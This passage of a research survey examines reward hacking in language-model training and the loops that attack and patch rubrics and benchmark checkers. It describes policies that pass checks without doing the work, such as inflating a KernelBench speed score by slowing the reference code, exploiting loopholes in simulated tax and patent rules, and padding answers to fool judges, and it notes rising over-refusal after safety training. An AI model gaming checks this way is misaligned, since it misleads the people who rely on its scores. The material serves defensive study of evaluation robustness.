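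This training raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's score on HealthBench-Hard from 22.5 to 36.6, while training on the fixed physicians' rubrics raised it to 27.8. A version that never used the physicians' rubrics reached 34.0, but it scored 41.7 on another set of medical questions, compared with 56.0 for the untrained model, and got worse at following instructions. Only the full method avoided these losses. Training on the fixed physicians' rubrics caused similar ones, so model-written criteria can't be the only cause. When Dai and colleagues ran *EvoRubrics* in their own set-up, it scored 0.493, compared with 0.533 for their full loop.

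Two other methods make smaller changes during training. *RARE* (2026) replaces only the criteria that no longer distinguish between answers, and the judge rescores the same answers before the policy learns from them. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to the policy's errors but keeps the original rubric's requirements.

### When the honest answer is too weak

Dai and colleagues' loop combines self-assessment with written standards. In the version shown in the table, a frozen copy of the policy fills every other role.

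| Step | What decides it | Type of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring an answer | The rubric, applied by the copy | Model-written standard |
| Writing the honest answer | The copy's own idea of a good answer | Self-assessment |
| Ranking the policy's answers without the rubric | The copy's overall opinion | Self-assessment |
| Accepting a criterion | A fixed rule about the judge's verdicts on the answers | Human-written rule, model verdicts |
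| Final test | Physicians' rubrics | Human-written standard |

The rubric can therefore improve only as far as the model can recognise a better answer. If the honest answer gives a wrong dose and the exploit gives no dose, a criterion that requires the wrong dose separates them and satisfies the rule. If both answers contain the same mistake, no accepted criterion can penalise it.

In 17% of cases there was no real exploit, and the comparison itself was wrong. The referee tended to pick longer or tidier answers and could not check laws, thresholds or arithmetic. In one tax case, it picked an answer that used a wrong threshold from a web page over one that had calculated the figures correctly. Repairing the rubric on that evidence would penalise the correct answer. In the legal and financial run, the share of cases without a real exploit rose from 19% in the first half of training to 30% in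 the second.

The honest answer also limits how demanding a rubric can be. If that answer scores 0.15 or less, the loop treats the rubric as impossible to satisfy and sends it for repair. But the rubric may be correct and require something the model doesn't know, which is what an expert would want to teach it.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, use a different reference point. Their method also writes poor answers that satisfy a rubric and turns the defects into new criteria. It then compares how often answers from a strong model and a weak one meet each criterion:

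edge = strong model's pass rate − weak model's pass rate

The method removes any criterion with an edge below −0.10, because it is probably rewarding the wrong thing. Tkachenko and colleagues tested the rubrics by using them to rank answers from eight other models and comparing the rankings with those from expert-written rubrics. The correlation rose from 0.362 to 0.388 after the attack step, to 0.408 after the method also filled other gaps and removed bad criteria, and to 0.428 after a second round. GPT-5.1 was the strong model and also wrote the rubrics, so comparing its answers with a much weaker model's can reveal criteria that favour the weaker answers, but not mistakes that GPT-5.1 makes consistently.

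## Do such loops ever run out of exploits?

No loop has clearly run out of exploits to repair, though in principle one could. The closest is a loop that repairs program-based checkers. It cut the success rate of known attacks on one benchmark from 62% to 0%. Other loops had more to find: a second round of attacks still improved Tkachenko and colleagues' rubrics, and in simulated systems of rules, a policy kept finding exploits through 100 rounds of patching. A loop can also stop because its attacker is too weak to find the remaining exploits.

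### Attacking and repairing a checker

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first audited five collections of command-line tasks for agents. They asked three frontier models to pass the checks on 1,968 tasks without doing the work or seeing the checkers' source code. At least one model succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) reported a figure of 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%), based on the same number of successful attacks.

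Many tasks had several unrelated exploits, so blocking one left the others open. Zhong and colleagues therefore repeated the repair in a loop with three roles, each filled by a model:

1. **The hacker** tries to pass the checker without solving the task. It gets up to three attempts, and if all of them fail, the loop stops.
2. **The fixer** studies a successful attack and edits the checker to block it.
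3. **The solver** attempts the task honestly against the edited checker. If it fails, the loop discards the edit and the fixer tries again.

Unlike the agents being tested, the hacker can also read the checker's source code. When tasks share checking code, fixers save general repairs in a common store that other tasks can use.

Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the hacker and fixer, then tested the repaired checkers with stronger models that could not see the source code. KernelBench tasks require code that runs a calculation on a graphics processor faster than a reference version. Terminal Bench contains varied command-line tasks. For the first row of the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro received descriptions of published exploits.

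| Test | KernelBench, before and after | Terminal Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Published exploits that worked | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks that worked | 76% → 0% | 39% → 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7's own attacks that worked | 61% → 0% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions accepted | 98% → 98% | 76% → 65% |

A weaker model could defend against stronger ones because it had more information. On one KernelBench task, a hacker that had read the source code saw that the score was a ratio of two running times and raised it by slowing down the reference version. None of 49 attempts without the source code found this exploit. The common store also helped, since the final checker for the KernelBench task used in the tests contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

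KernelBench may still have exploits despite the zeros. The loop's own hacker was still finding new ones after 14 iterations. Zhong and colleagues generated the test attacks once and rescored them against each version of the checker, so the attackers never learned what had worked. A policy in training gets a reward for every attempt and can adjust. Even for attackers that don't adapt, zero successes in 49 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 6%.

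### Patches that reject good work

The checker accepted 98% of honest solutions on KernelBench only after an extra repair. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. This solution didn't load custom code in the standard way, so it still passed when the fixer blocked that method. Before the repair, the final checker stopped every test attack but also rejected every honest solution, so a policy trained against it would have learned nothing.

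During one iteration, the fixer happened to notice that the patch was too broad and narrowed it, but the broad version then came back from the shared store. After the run, Zhong and colleagues showed the fixer an honest solution that had failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The final checker accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Claude's, and still blocked every test attack.

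The same change was harmful in the checker from iteration 5, where it raised the success rate of published exploits from 5% to 41%. The excessive restriction had been blocking real exploits that no narrower patch yet covered, so whether a restriction is safe to remove depends on which other patches are in place.

On Terminal Bench, a model did act as the solver, but the share of honest solutions accepted still fell by 11 points. One successful solver shows only that some valid solution still passes. In a task on debugging a statistical model, for example, the fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation, which blocked attackers who faked the result but also failed solvers who had made a legitimate change to the method.

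Zeng and colleagues checked each patch in three ways. A reviewer model looked for changes to what the task requires, the patched checker had to accept a stored set of known good solutions, and a fresh solver attempted the task. On Terminal Bench, the share of Opus 5's honest solutions that were accepted fell from 93.1% to 91.2% with these checks, but to 71.2% without them. The fresh solver caught errors that the stored solutions did not reveal. In one case, a patched checker accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected a new one because it no longer passed along a file the new solution needed.

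The rubric loops have weaker protection, because Dai and colleagues test a criterion on a single honest answer and *RubricArmor* relies on a reviewer's opinion.

### When the attacker gives up too soon

Zhong and colleagues also ran a KernelBench loop in which the hacker could not read the source code and fixers did not share repairs. It stopped after two iterations, when the hacker found no further exploits, but 52% of the published exploits still worked on the resulting checker. The loop with a better-informed hacker ran longer because that hacker kept finding real faults.

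Three failed attacks are weak evidence of safety. If each attempt finds an exploit with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance that three attempts all miss it = (1 − p)³

For an exploit that turns up once in 1,000 attempts, this is 99.7%. A training run with 512 answers per step would produce the same exploit about once every two steps and reward the policy each time.

Zeng and colleagues measured how much further repair helps. Before the loop began, they moved the checker to a separate environment that received only the agent's output files, so the agent could no longer tamper with the checker directly. The weaker GPT-5.6-Luna then ran the loop on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, and Claude Opus 5 attacked the results.

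| State of the checker | Attacks that worked without the source code | Attacks that worked with the source code | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Isolated, not yet repaired | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 iterations | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 iterations | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 10 iterations | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| After 15 iterations | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

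With the source code, the success rate fell by almost 10 points an iteration over the first two iterations, but by only 0.8 over the last five. Even if it kept falling at that later rate, it would take about 80 more iterations to reach zero.

The attacker's access to the source code mattered even more on KernelBench. After the follow-up loop, Opus 5 failed in every attack without the source code but succeeded in 81.1% of attacks with it. The checker still had faults and was safe mainly because attackers could not see them. A policy in training falls between these two cases, since it never reads the checker but gets feedback from it many thousands of times. Zeng and colleagues leave training against the hardened checkers to future work, so it's unclear which figure better predicts what would happen in training.

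For rubrics, the answer also depends on what counts as an exploit. *RubricArmor* reports that its gains level off within eight rounds, and more than half of its rubrics stop changing early. But it counts an attack only if the answer meets every criterion. GRPO would still reinforce a badly flawed answer that misses one criterion in ten if the other rollouts scored lower. Dai and colleagues repaired their rubrics before training, which cut the adversary's average lead from 0.43 to 0.01, but only 22% of the repaired rubrics gave the honest answer the required lead of 0.20. During training, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 patched cases.

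### A loop that did not settle

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied patching loopholes while a policy trains. Their test environment, SocioHack, has 72 simulated rule systems, covering areas such as tax law, airline ticketing and drug patents. For 32 of them, they took real regulations with documented loopholes and removed the amendments that had closed them. They planted loopholes in another 20, then rewrote those as fictional worlds to make the last 20.

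The policy reads the rules and a scoring rubric, then writes a plan to score as many points as possible. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. A separate model, which never changes during training, works out which actions the plan involves, simulates their effects and calculates the score. The reward is

- 0 if the plan breaks an existing patch or is malformed
- otherwise, the plan's rank among the valid plans in its group (from 0 to 1), plus 1 if it beats the best score so far or 0.5 if it doesn't

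After each iteration, a model turns every successful exploit into a written rule against it. The policy sees these rules in its next prompt.

Most runs lasted 10 iterations, but Liu and colleagues extended five of them to 100. The last column gives the share of the real amendments that would have closed at least one of the exploits found.

| Rules | Exploits found | Iteration with the highest score | Real amendments matched |
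|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | 46 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 70% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 70% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 80% |

The highest scores all came in the first half of training, so later exploits earned less, but the policy kept finding new ones. Liu and colleagues found that many patches prohibited the visible form of an exploit without addressing its mechanism. In the drug patent and credit card runs, later plans complied with the wording of the patches but kept the same basic strategy.

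A patch makes one strategy worthless but leaves the scoring rubric and the simulator unchanged, so whatever caused the strategy to be rewarded is still there. The policy then gets more reward by finding a variation that the patch doesn't cover. Similarly, if the clinical-note rubric banned each invented finding by name but didn't require findings to come from the transcript, a model could still invent others.

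In four of the five long runs, no plan passed in the final iteration, so the results don't show that the policy could have kept finding exploits indefinitely. The patches might have blocked the exploits, or they might have become so strict that they allowed almost nothing. These explanations are hard to tell apart because SocioHack has no solver to test whether an honest plan would still pass.

### What failed to stop the exploits

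Liu and colleagues tried several ways of discouraging exploits without repairing the rules. When they asked the policy to criticise its own plans, it caught only 37% of the loopholes it had found. It was best at catching exploits with obvious legal or ethical implications, and often missed those that depended on unclear procedures or on how several rules interact.

They also multiplied the penalties in the scoring rubric by up to 20. The policy took longer to find its first exploit but still found most of the historical loopholes, probably because a good exploit avoids the penalised event altogether, so the size of the penalty makes no difference.

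Other defences limited how far or how freely the policy could change during training. In three environments, the exploits found without any defence matched 70% of the real amendments. The best defence, which made the policy's answers less varied, reduced this to 57%. But it also limits the exploration the policy needs to find legitimate improvements. Liu and colleagues advise reading these negative results narrowly because they did not test human review, formal analysis of the rules or monitoring after deployment.

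Training may also have contributed less to the discoveries than the headline result suggests. On the historical rules, the trained policy's exploits matched 61% of the real amendments, while the same number of plans sampled from the untrained model matched 54%, perhaps because its pretraining data described well-known loopholes. On the fictional rules, the untrained model did better, with 61% against the trained policy's 52%. Training most clearly added persistence, because the untrained model matched only 43% of the historical amendments when prompted with the growing list of patches.

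### Repairing the reward before the policy

A patch that only adds a prohibition leaves the faulty reward in place. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) study safety training, where a reward model scores the answers. They repair the reward first and then retrain the policy.

An attacking model combines a harmful topic with a role, a goal and a plausible justification to write a deceptive request. It also writes one harmful and one safe answer. A judge grades the policy's own answer for harm, and the reward model scores the answers. This separates three kinds of failure:

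| What goes wrong | What the repair changes |
|---|---|
| The reward model favours a harmful answer, but the policy does not write one | The reward model |
| The policy writes a harmful answer, but the reward model gives it a low score | The policy |
| The policy writes a harmful answer and the reward model gives it a high score | Both |

The order of repair matters most when both the policy and the reward model fail, since the old reward model would reward the retrained policy for the same harmful answer again. Liang and colleagues therefore fine-tune the reward model on its mistakes first, then train the policy with the corrected version. The judge that found the failures gives no rewards during this repair, so the policy can't be optimized directly for the judge's approval. But the judge still determines which failures enter the training data, so any it misses are unlikely to be repaired.

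In the first round, 63.5% of the attacks exposed a failure. After one repair, only 4.3% did in the second round. On HarmBench, a separate safety test, the share of safe answers rose from 75% to 95%. It reached 86% when Liang and colleagues repaired only the policy, though with somewhat less training data.

A model that refuses harmless requests is the equivalent of an over-strict patch. The share of harmless requests that the policy refused rose from 7% to 10%, and to 19% when Liang and colleagues left out training examples of harmless requests that look dangerous. They describe the remaining 4.3% as mostly ambiguous cases and argue that removing them all would make the model refuse too much. There may be no correct patch for cases where people disagree about whether an answer is harmful.

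The 4.3% is also specific to the kind of attack Liang and colleagues used. Their policy had only 1.7 billion parameters, and every attack was a single message built from a fixed set of components. They note that the method may miss failures in longer conversations and does not cover some specialised attacks. More human checking of the judge would not change this, since three security researchers already agreed with it on at least 96% of a sample.

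### Why some loops come closer than others

These studies differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate the cause of success. The best comparison is between KernelBench and Terminal Bench, because Zhong and colleagues used nearly the same method on both.

| Loop | How precise the task is | Test that good work still passes | What a patch changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Correct output, measured speed | A reference solution, with a later correction | The checker shared by all tasks |
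| Terminal Bench | Varies from task to task | An honest attempt by a model | Mostly the checker for one task |
| SocioHack | Points are precise, but the purpose of the rules is only partly stated | None | A list of prohibited strategies |
| ARES | Clear for most requests, disputed for some | Harmless requests in the training data and final test | The reward model, then the policy |

A precise task makes it easier to tell an exploit from an unusual but valid solution, so the fixer can be strict without rejecting good work. KernelBench also used the same checker for all its tasks, so each repair applied to all of them. Rubrics for medical or legal work usually have neither advantage.

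Repeated attacks help most when they lead the fixer to the underlying fault. In one Terminal Bench task, Zeng and colleagues compared their loop with a single repair based on a collection of earlier attacks. Both added tests, but the single repair left its tests dependent on a component that the agent could alter. Attacks on the loop's successive versions exposed this dependence, and the fixer removed it. Opus 5, attacking with access to the source code, then beat the single repair in all three attempts and the loop's version in none.

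Across all 102 tasks, the single repair let through 83.3% of such attacks when each patch had to pass the validity checks, compared with 63.1% for the loop. The gain therefore came from attacking the repaired version again, and a larger collection of old attacks can't replace that step.

Patching the checker cannot fix some faults. In one Terminal Bench task, the agent must securely erase a file by overwriting it several times. From inside the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so no check of the final state can distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need a different test environment. Similarly, a judge that sees only a legal memo cannot tell whether it meets a criterion requiring its author to have read every cited case.

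## What should people supply, and what can the model do?

A repair loop can show that a judge is unable to check some criterion in a legal memo, but it can't determine whether to drop the criterion, give the judge more evidence or accept the gap, because that depends on what the memo is for. One way to combine the two methods is to have people make such decisions, state priorities and limits, and supply a small set of trusted examples, while models do the work that has to be repeated thousands of times. Experiments in mathematics suggest that outside checks on a fraction of the answers can work nearly as well as a full answer key, but only if the answers to check are chosen well.

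### Dividing the work

For clinical notes, the division might look like this.

| Task | What people do | What models do |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Decide, for example, that accuracy matters more than completeness | Write criteria for each consultation that reflect this |
| Limits | Rule out invented findings, however good the rest of the note is | Check every rollout for violations |
| Trusted examples | Grade a few hundred notes, including short good ones and polished bad ones | Test every new judge, rubric and patch against them |
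| Exploits | Read a sample of suspected cases | Search for exploits before and during training |
| Patches | Approve or reject a sample, starting with those that affect most prompts | Draft the patches and rerun the old tests |
| Final test | Write separate rubrics and grade some notes directly | Apply those rubrics to the remaining notes |

An hour of human work has more effect when spent on these tasks than on ordinary grading, because a limit applies to every note, while a verdict on a single note affects only one reward. An incomplete standard can also help. On *RubricBench*, two randomly chosen human criteria helped a judge more than the judge's own complete list did.

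The trusted examples would work like the tests that programmers rerun after each change to their code. *Reward Engine* (2026), a method for agents that use tools, tests rewards this way. It tries a reward on counterexamples before use, accepts a repair only if the repaired version passes a test on all the cases collected so far, and freezes the reward while it is in use. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang and colleagues revise each rubric for at most ten rounds and also keep it fixed throughout training. Freezing makes scores from different steps comparable and gives people a definite version to review. However, a fixed rubric covers less as the policy changes, so a long run would have to pause occasionally for a new version.

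### Which labels are worth buying

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three small Qwen3 models on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They based the reward on the majority answer for 80% of the problems and on the correct answer for the other 20%.

To choose those problems, they asked how much a label would change the training update:

gap = √(sum over rollouts of (advantage with the correct answer − advantage with the majority answer)²)

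Suppose five of eight rollouts agree on a wrong answer. If two of the other three are right, the gap is about 5.3. If none is right, it is about 2.8, because the label then only keeps the model from learning the wrong answer, and there is no correct rollout to reinforce.

Nobody can compute the gap without the correct answer, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers that use features such as the spread and length of the answers. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right, and the method uses that answer as the label for the problems where it seems most likely to be right. The second estimates the gap for the remaining problems. The method adds correct answers to those with the largest estimated gaps and drops the others from training. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

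| Labels | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, majority vote only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, chosen by how much the answers varied | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20%, chosen by the true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20%, chosen by the classifiers, with doubtful problems dropped | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All problems | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

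Random labels were no better than none, and training still collapsed, because rewards still came from wrong majorities on many of the other problems. The row for the true gap is 2 to 4 points below the classifiers, which is more surprising because the true gap uses information that a developer would not have.

Much of the difference probably comes from dropping the doubtful problems. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the labelled problems, without any majority votes, every other way of choosing labels, including random choice, did better than before. Leaving out unreliable rewards can therefore matter as much as obtaining reliable ones. If the same holds for rubrics, prompts should be left out of training when the judge's verdicts are doubtful and no expert is available.

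### Asking for a proof

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used no human answers. The policy wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a separate system tried to prove the most common answer in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a program can check. If the proof succeeded, solutions with that answer received a reward of 1 and the others received 0. If it failed, solutions with that answer received a small penalty, and each remaining solution scored higher when more of the remaining solutions shared its answer. This method needs only one proof attempt for every eight solutions.

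On average across nine benchmarks, the results matched training with the real answers.

| Policy | Majority vote | Vote with a proof check | Real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.9 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

Answers accepted by the Lean check were right 84.5% of the time, compared with 75.9% for those accepted by a language-model judge. Lean checks proofs reliably, but a model first has to translate the problem into Lean, and it can prove a statement that differs from the original question.

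One comparison in the paper is a reason to be cautious about small differences. In a variant of the method, the majority answer earned the reward even when the proof attempt failed. By the paper's formula, this is the same as plain voting, since the majority wins either way. Yet Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.2 with the variant and 41.4 with plain voting. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that rewarding unproved answers speeds up collapse. But unless the two runs differed in some other way, the same reward can produce results 7 points apart, nearly three times the method's advantage over voting for this model.

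A weak check can also help if it doesn't decide the answer on its own. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with a checker whose approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Giving approved answers extra weight in the vote improved on plain voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding every answer the checker rejected made results worse.

### Using a trusted checker on some of the steps

In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing a faulty checker, which accepted any answer containing a certain word, with a correct one at regular intervals. With the word that had made accuracy level off, a correct check every ten steps was enough for the policy to keep improving, though more slowly than with correct checks throughout. With the word that had made training collapse, correct checks every ten steps only slowed the collapse, while correct checks every two steps prevented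 it.

In most cases, the policy kept using the word. The faulty checker then approved every answer, so it no longer harmed training but contributed nothing to it either. The policy learned only during the steps with the correct checker, when it had to solve the problem as well as include the word.

People would take too long to do the correct checker's job. The runs had 500 steps with 256 answers each, so checking every second step would mean checking 64,000 answers. At five minutes per answer, that would take more than 5,000 hours, and even checking every tenth step would take over 1,000. It makes more sense for people to help repair the checker, because a repair applies to every later step.

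Egashira and colleagues also offer a way to decide which fault to repair first. They tried many three-token phrases as the trigger and computed the average true advantage of the answers containing each one. A common phrase with a negative average, meaning that it appeared mostly in worse answers, made training collapse. A common phrase with a positive average usually made accuracy level off, and a rare one with a negative average tended to disappear without doing harm. A developer who suspects that a stock disclaimer is raising the scores of clinical notes could have physicians grade a few dozen notes with and without it. If the disclaimer is common and the notes that contain it are worse, it should be among the first faults to repair.

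### Letting a judge set a rubric aside

Trusted examples can also teach a judge to recognise a bad rubric. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, started with 5,000 pairs of answers and a recorded preference for each. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote 16 rubrics per pair, and they measured how each rubric affected the same model's choice:

margin = log(probability of choosing the better answer) − log(probability of choosing the worse one)

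Suppose the model picks the better answer with probability 0.6 without a rubric, a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 0.8 gives a margin of 1.39 and counts as helpful. One that lowers it to 0.3 gives a margin of −0.85 and counts as misleading. A rubric that lowers it only to 0.55 counts as neither, since the model is still more likely to pick the better answer.

Kawabata and Sugawara trained a rubric writer and a judge on the most helpful and most misleading rubric for each pair of answers. The judge first labels a rubric as helpful or misleading. If the rubric is labelled misleading, the judge compares the answers again without it. The table gives average accuracy on four preference benchmarks.

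| Base model | Trained judge, no rubric | With the base model's own rubric | Full method | With a rubric from a 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B | 55.0% | 52.8% | 58.3% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7% | 75.6% | 78.5% | 78.4% |

For Qwen3-8B, the method did as well as using rubrics from a model four times as large. Tulu3-8B remained 12 points behind, presumably because a judge that learns to ignore bad rubrics still lacks good ones. The better judgements also led to better policies. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general requests, policies trained on the new judge's preferences had length-adjusted win rates 3 to 6 points higher than policies trained on the preferences of a judge without rubrics.

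A judge that can ignore rubrics might also ignore a rule against inventing findings, so this permission suits criteria written by models but not limits set by people. The method also assumes that the recorded preferences are right. If a preference is mistaken, a sound rubric that contradicts it is classed as misleading.

### What laboratories report

The Chinese company Moonshot AI uses a similar combination. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model compares pairs of its own answers on tasks such as creative writing and ranks them using three sets of rubrics. The core rubrics cover clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone. The prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking, and forbid opening with praise for the user or explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot's data team wrote the third set for particular kinds of instruction. Some criteria can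 be mandatory, but the model may otherwise weigh the rubrics against its own judgement.

Moonshot first used a mixture of preference datasets to train the model to judge. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the judge on answers to tasks with checkable results, hoping this would also improve its judgement of writing and conversation. Moonshot reports that it did, but gives no figures and no comparison with a judge that was not updated.

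The rule against self-praise targets the exploit that misled the judge in Meta's project. But according to the report, the human-written prescriptive rules also penalise hedges such as "I might be wrong", so the model may sound more certain than it should.

DeepSeek has moved in the same direction. In 2024, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* described using the model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, taking the majority of six votes raised the model's accuracy from 87.0% to 89.6%. For *DeepSeek-V4*, the company stopped using separate reward models for tasks that are hard to verify, and the model being trained judged its own answers instead. The report says this took only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but doesn't say how many or compare the results with those of a separate judge. DeepSeek also trained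 more than ten specialist models and then taught a single model to imitate them, so it is hard to tell from the final model's scores how much self-assessment contributed.

Shan and Shao also find rubric-like criteria in the reports on Qwen3 and GLM-5, but note that laboratories often document such practices only in part. Meituan describes in more detail how it generates rubrics along with its tool-use tasks. It checks over several rounds that each rubric accepts any valid sequence of actions and rejects wrong or incomplete ones. These checks are possible because a program can run the actions, unlike the advice in a legal memo.

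### Can people keep up with the reviewing?

A loop can produce cases far faster than experts can review them. Dai and colleagues collected 12,147 suspected exploits, which would take about 2,000 hours to review at ten minutes each.

Reviewing a random sample takes much less work. If reviewers read 200 randomly chosen patches and find nothing wrong, the share of bad patches is probably below 1.5%, because at that rate they would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. But training reinforces exploits that raise the reward, so even one bad patch in a thousand may be enough to cause a problem. Reviewers should therefore also look at the patches that change the reward most, affect the most prompts or cause the most disagreement among judges. The poor results from random labels in mathematics also support this targeted review, although nobody has run that experiment with reviews of rubrics.

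People who only read a patch may also miss what is wrong with it, as the models in *Rubrics on Trial* often did. Yang and colleagues tested only models, but experts could take the same test. Until they do, it would be sensible to show reviewers the patch's text along with a few answers whose scores it raises or lowers.

Most patches could take effect immediately and be easy to reverse, with prior approval required only for changes to the limits. This keeps training moving, although some steps will run under a bad patch.

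### Do human standards hold back a strong model?

A policy that meets every criterion in a rubric can learn nothing more from it, and an answer that goes beyond what the rubric's author knows may even lose points. Some results already point this way. Ding and colleagues got a weaker policy by training on physicians' fixed rubrics than by training on rubrics that a model kept adapting. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 was better than human experts at choosing experiments. If physicians had to approve every criterion, a model that knew more medicine than they did could learn to hide its extra knowledge.

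How closely a rubric ties the policy to its author's opinion depends on the kind of criterion. "Recommends drug X" ties it closely, whereas "Gives the findings that support the recommendation" leaves room for a better treatment. Evidence can also override the author's judgement. The proof check used by Chen and colleagues can confirm an answer that no person has worked out, and an experiment or a patient's recovery can show that an expert was wrong.

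Cases are harder when no such result is available and the experts can't follow the argument. Removing human standards doesn't help there, because a rising score could mean either that the policy has surpassed its graders or that it has learned to impress them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict also fooled the stronger judge used for testing. Judged by score alone, their 89.6% win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark graded by models, would have looked like a great success.

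### What self-run loops show

The best evidence against a large human role is that training loops already work without one. Dai and colleagues found this using frozen copies of the policy for every other role in the loop, and no physician wrote or approved a training rubric.

But physicians wrote the rubrics for the test. Without those rubrics, the only evidence of improvement would have been scores from the same models that ran the loop. The experiment used physicians' rubrics for evaluation instead of training, which still saves them a lot of work. Writing rubrics for a few hundred test tasks is manageable, and developers can reuse them for many training runs.

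If developers repeatedly use the same test to choose between methods, settings and stopping points, they gradually fit their system to it. They can guard against this by making these choices with half the tasks and leaving the other half unused until the end, though this makes the estimates less precise. If scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.3, an average over 500 tasks is uncertain by about 2.6 points either way, and an average over 250 by about 3.7.

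Human-written test rubrics also have gaps, and the grader that applies these rubrics is usually a model. Physicians should therefore compare some of the final answers directly, without a rubric or a model judge. That would catch padding that earns points under the criteria, and fluently written mistakes that the judge accepts.

### Comparisons nobody has made

The main practical question is how to use limited expert time. Suppose a developer has $30,000, which buys 300 hours at $100 an hour. The times per item below are assumptions.

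| Use of the budget | What it buys |
|---|---|
| Write complete rubrics | 300 rubrics at one hour each |
| Write some rubrics as examples for a model | 100 rubrics, with 200 hours left to correct the model's |
| Give verdicts to train and test the judge | 3,600 graded answers at five minutes each |
| Review rubrics or patches that a model drafted | 1,800 reviews at ten minutes each |
| Hire no experts | A stronger judge and more rollouts |

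A fair test would start each option from the same policy and prompt pool, repeat every run several times, and grade the results with rubrics from experts who had no part in the training. Gupta and Joshi report no comparison of human rubrics and self-assessment at an equal budget in their 58 studies.

The rubric experiments closest to this question each leave part of it untested. Ding and colleagues used the same physicians' rubrics in their full method and in the training run they compared it with. Rezaei and colleagues added a model's criteria to human-written rubrics, but did not try spending the same money on more human rubrics. Dash and colleagues compared the policy with outside judges, but models wrote all the checklists.

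It would also be useful to repeat Wang and colleagues' experiment with rubric verdicts in place of mathematics answers. One policy would train with expert verdicts on a random 20% of prompts, and another with expert verdicts on the 20% where a mistake by the judge would change the update most. Experts often disagree about clinical notes and legal memos, so their verdicts would be less reliable than an answer key, and targeting might just select the cases on which they disagree.
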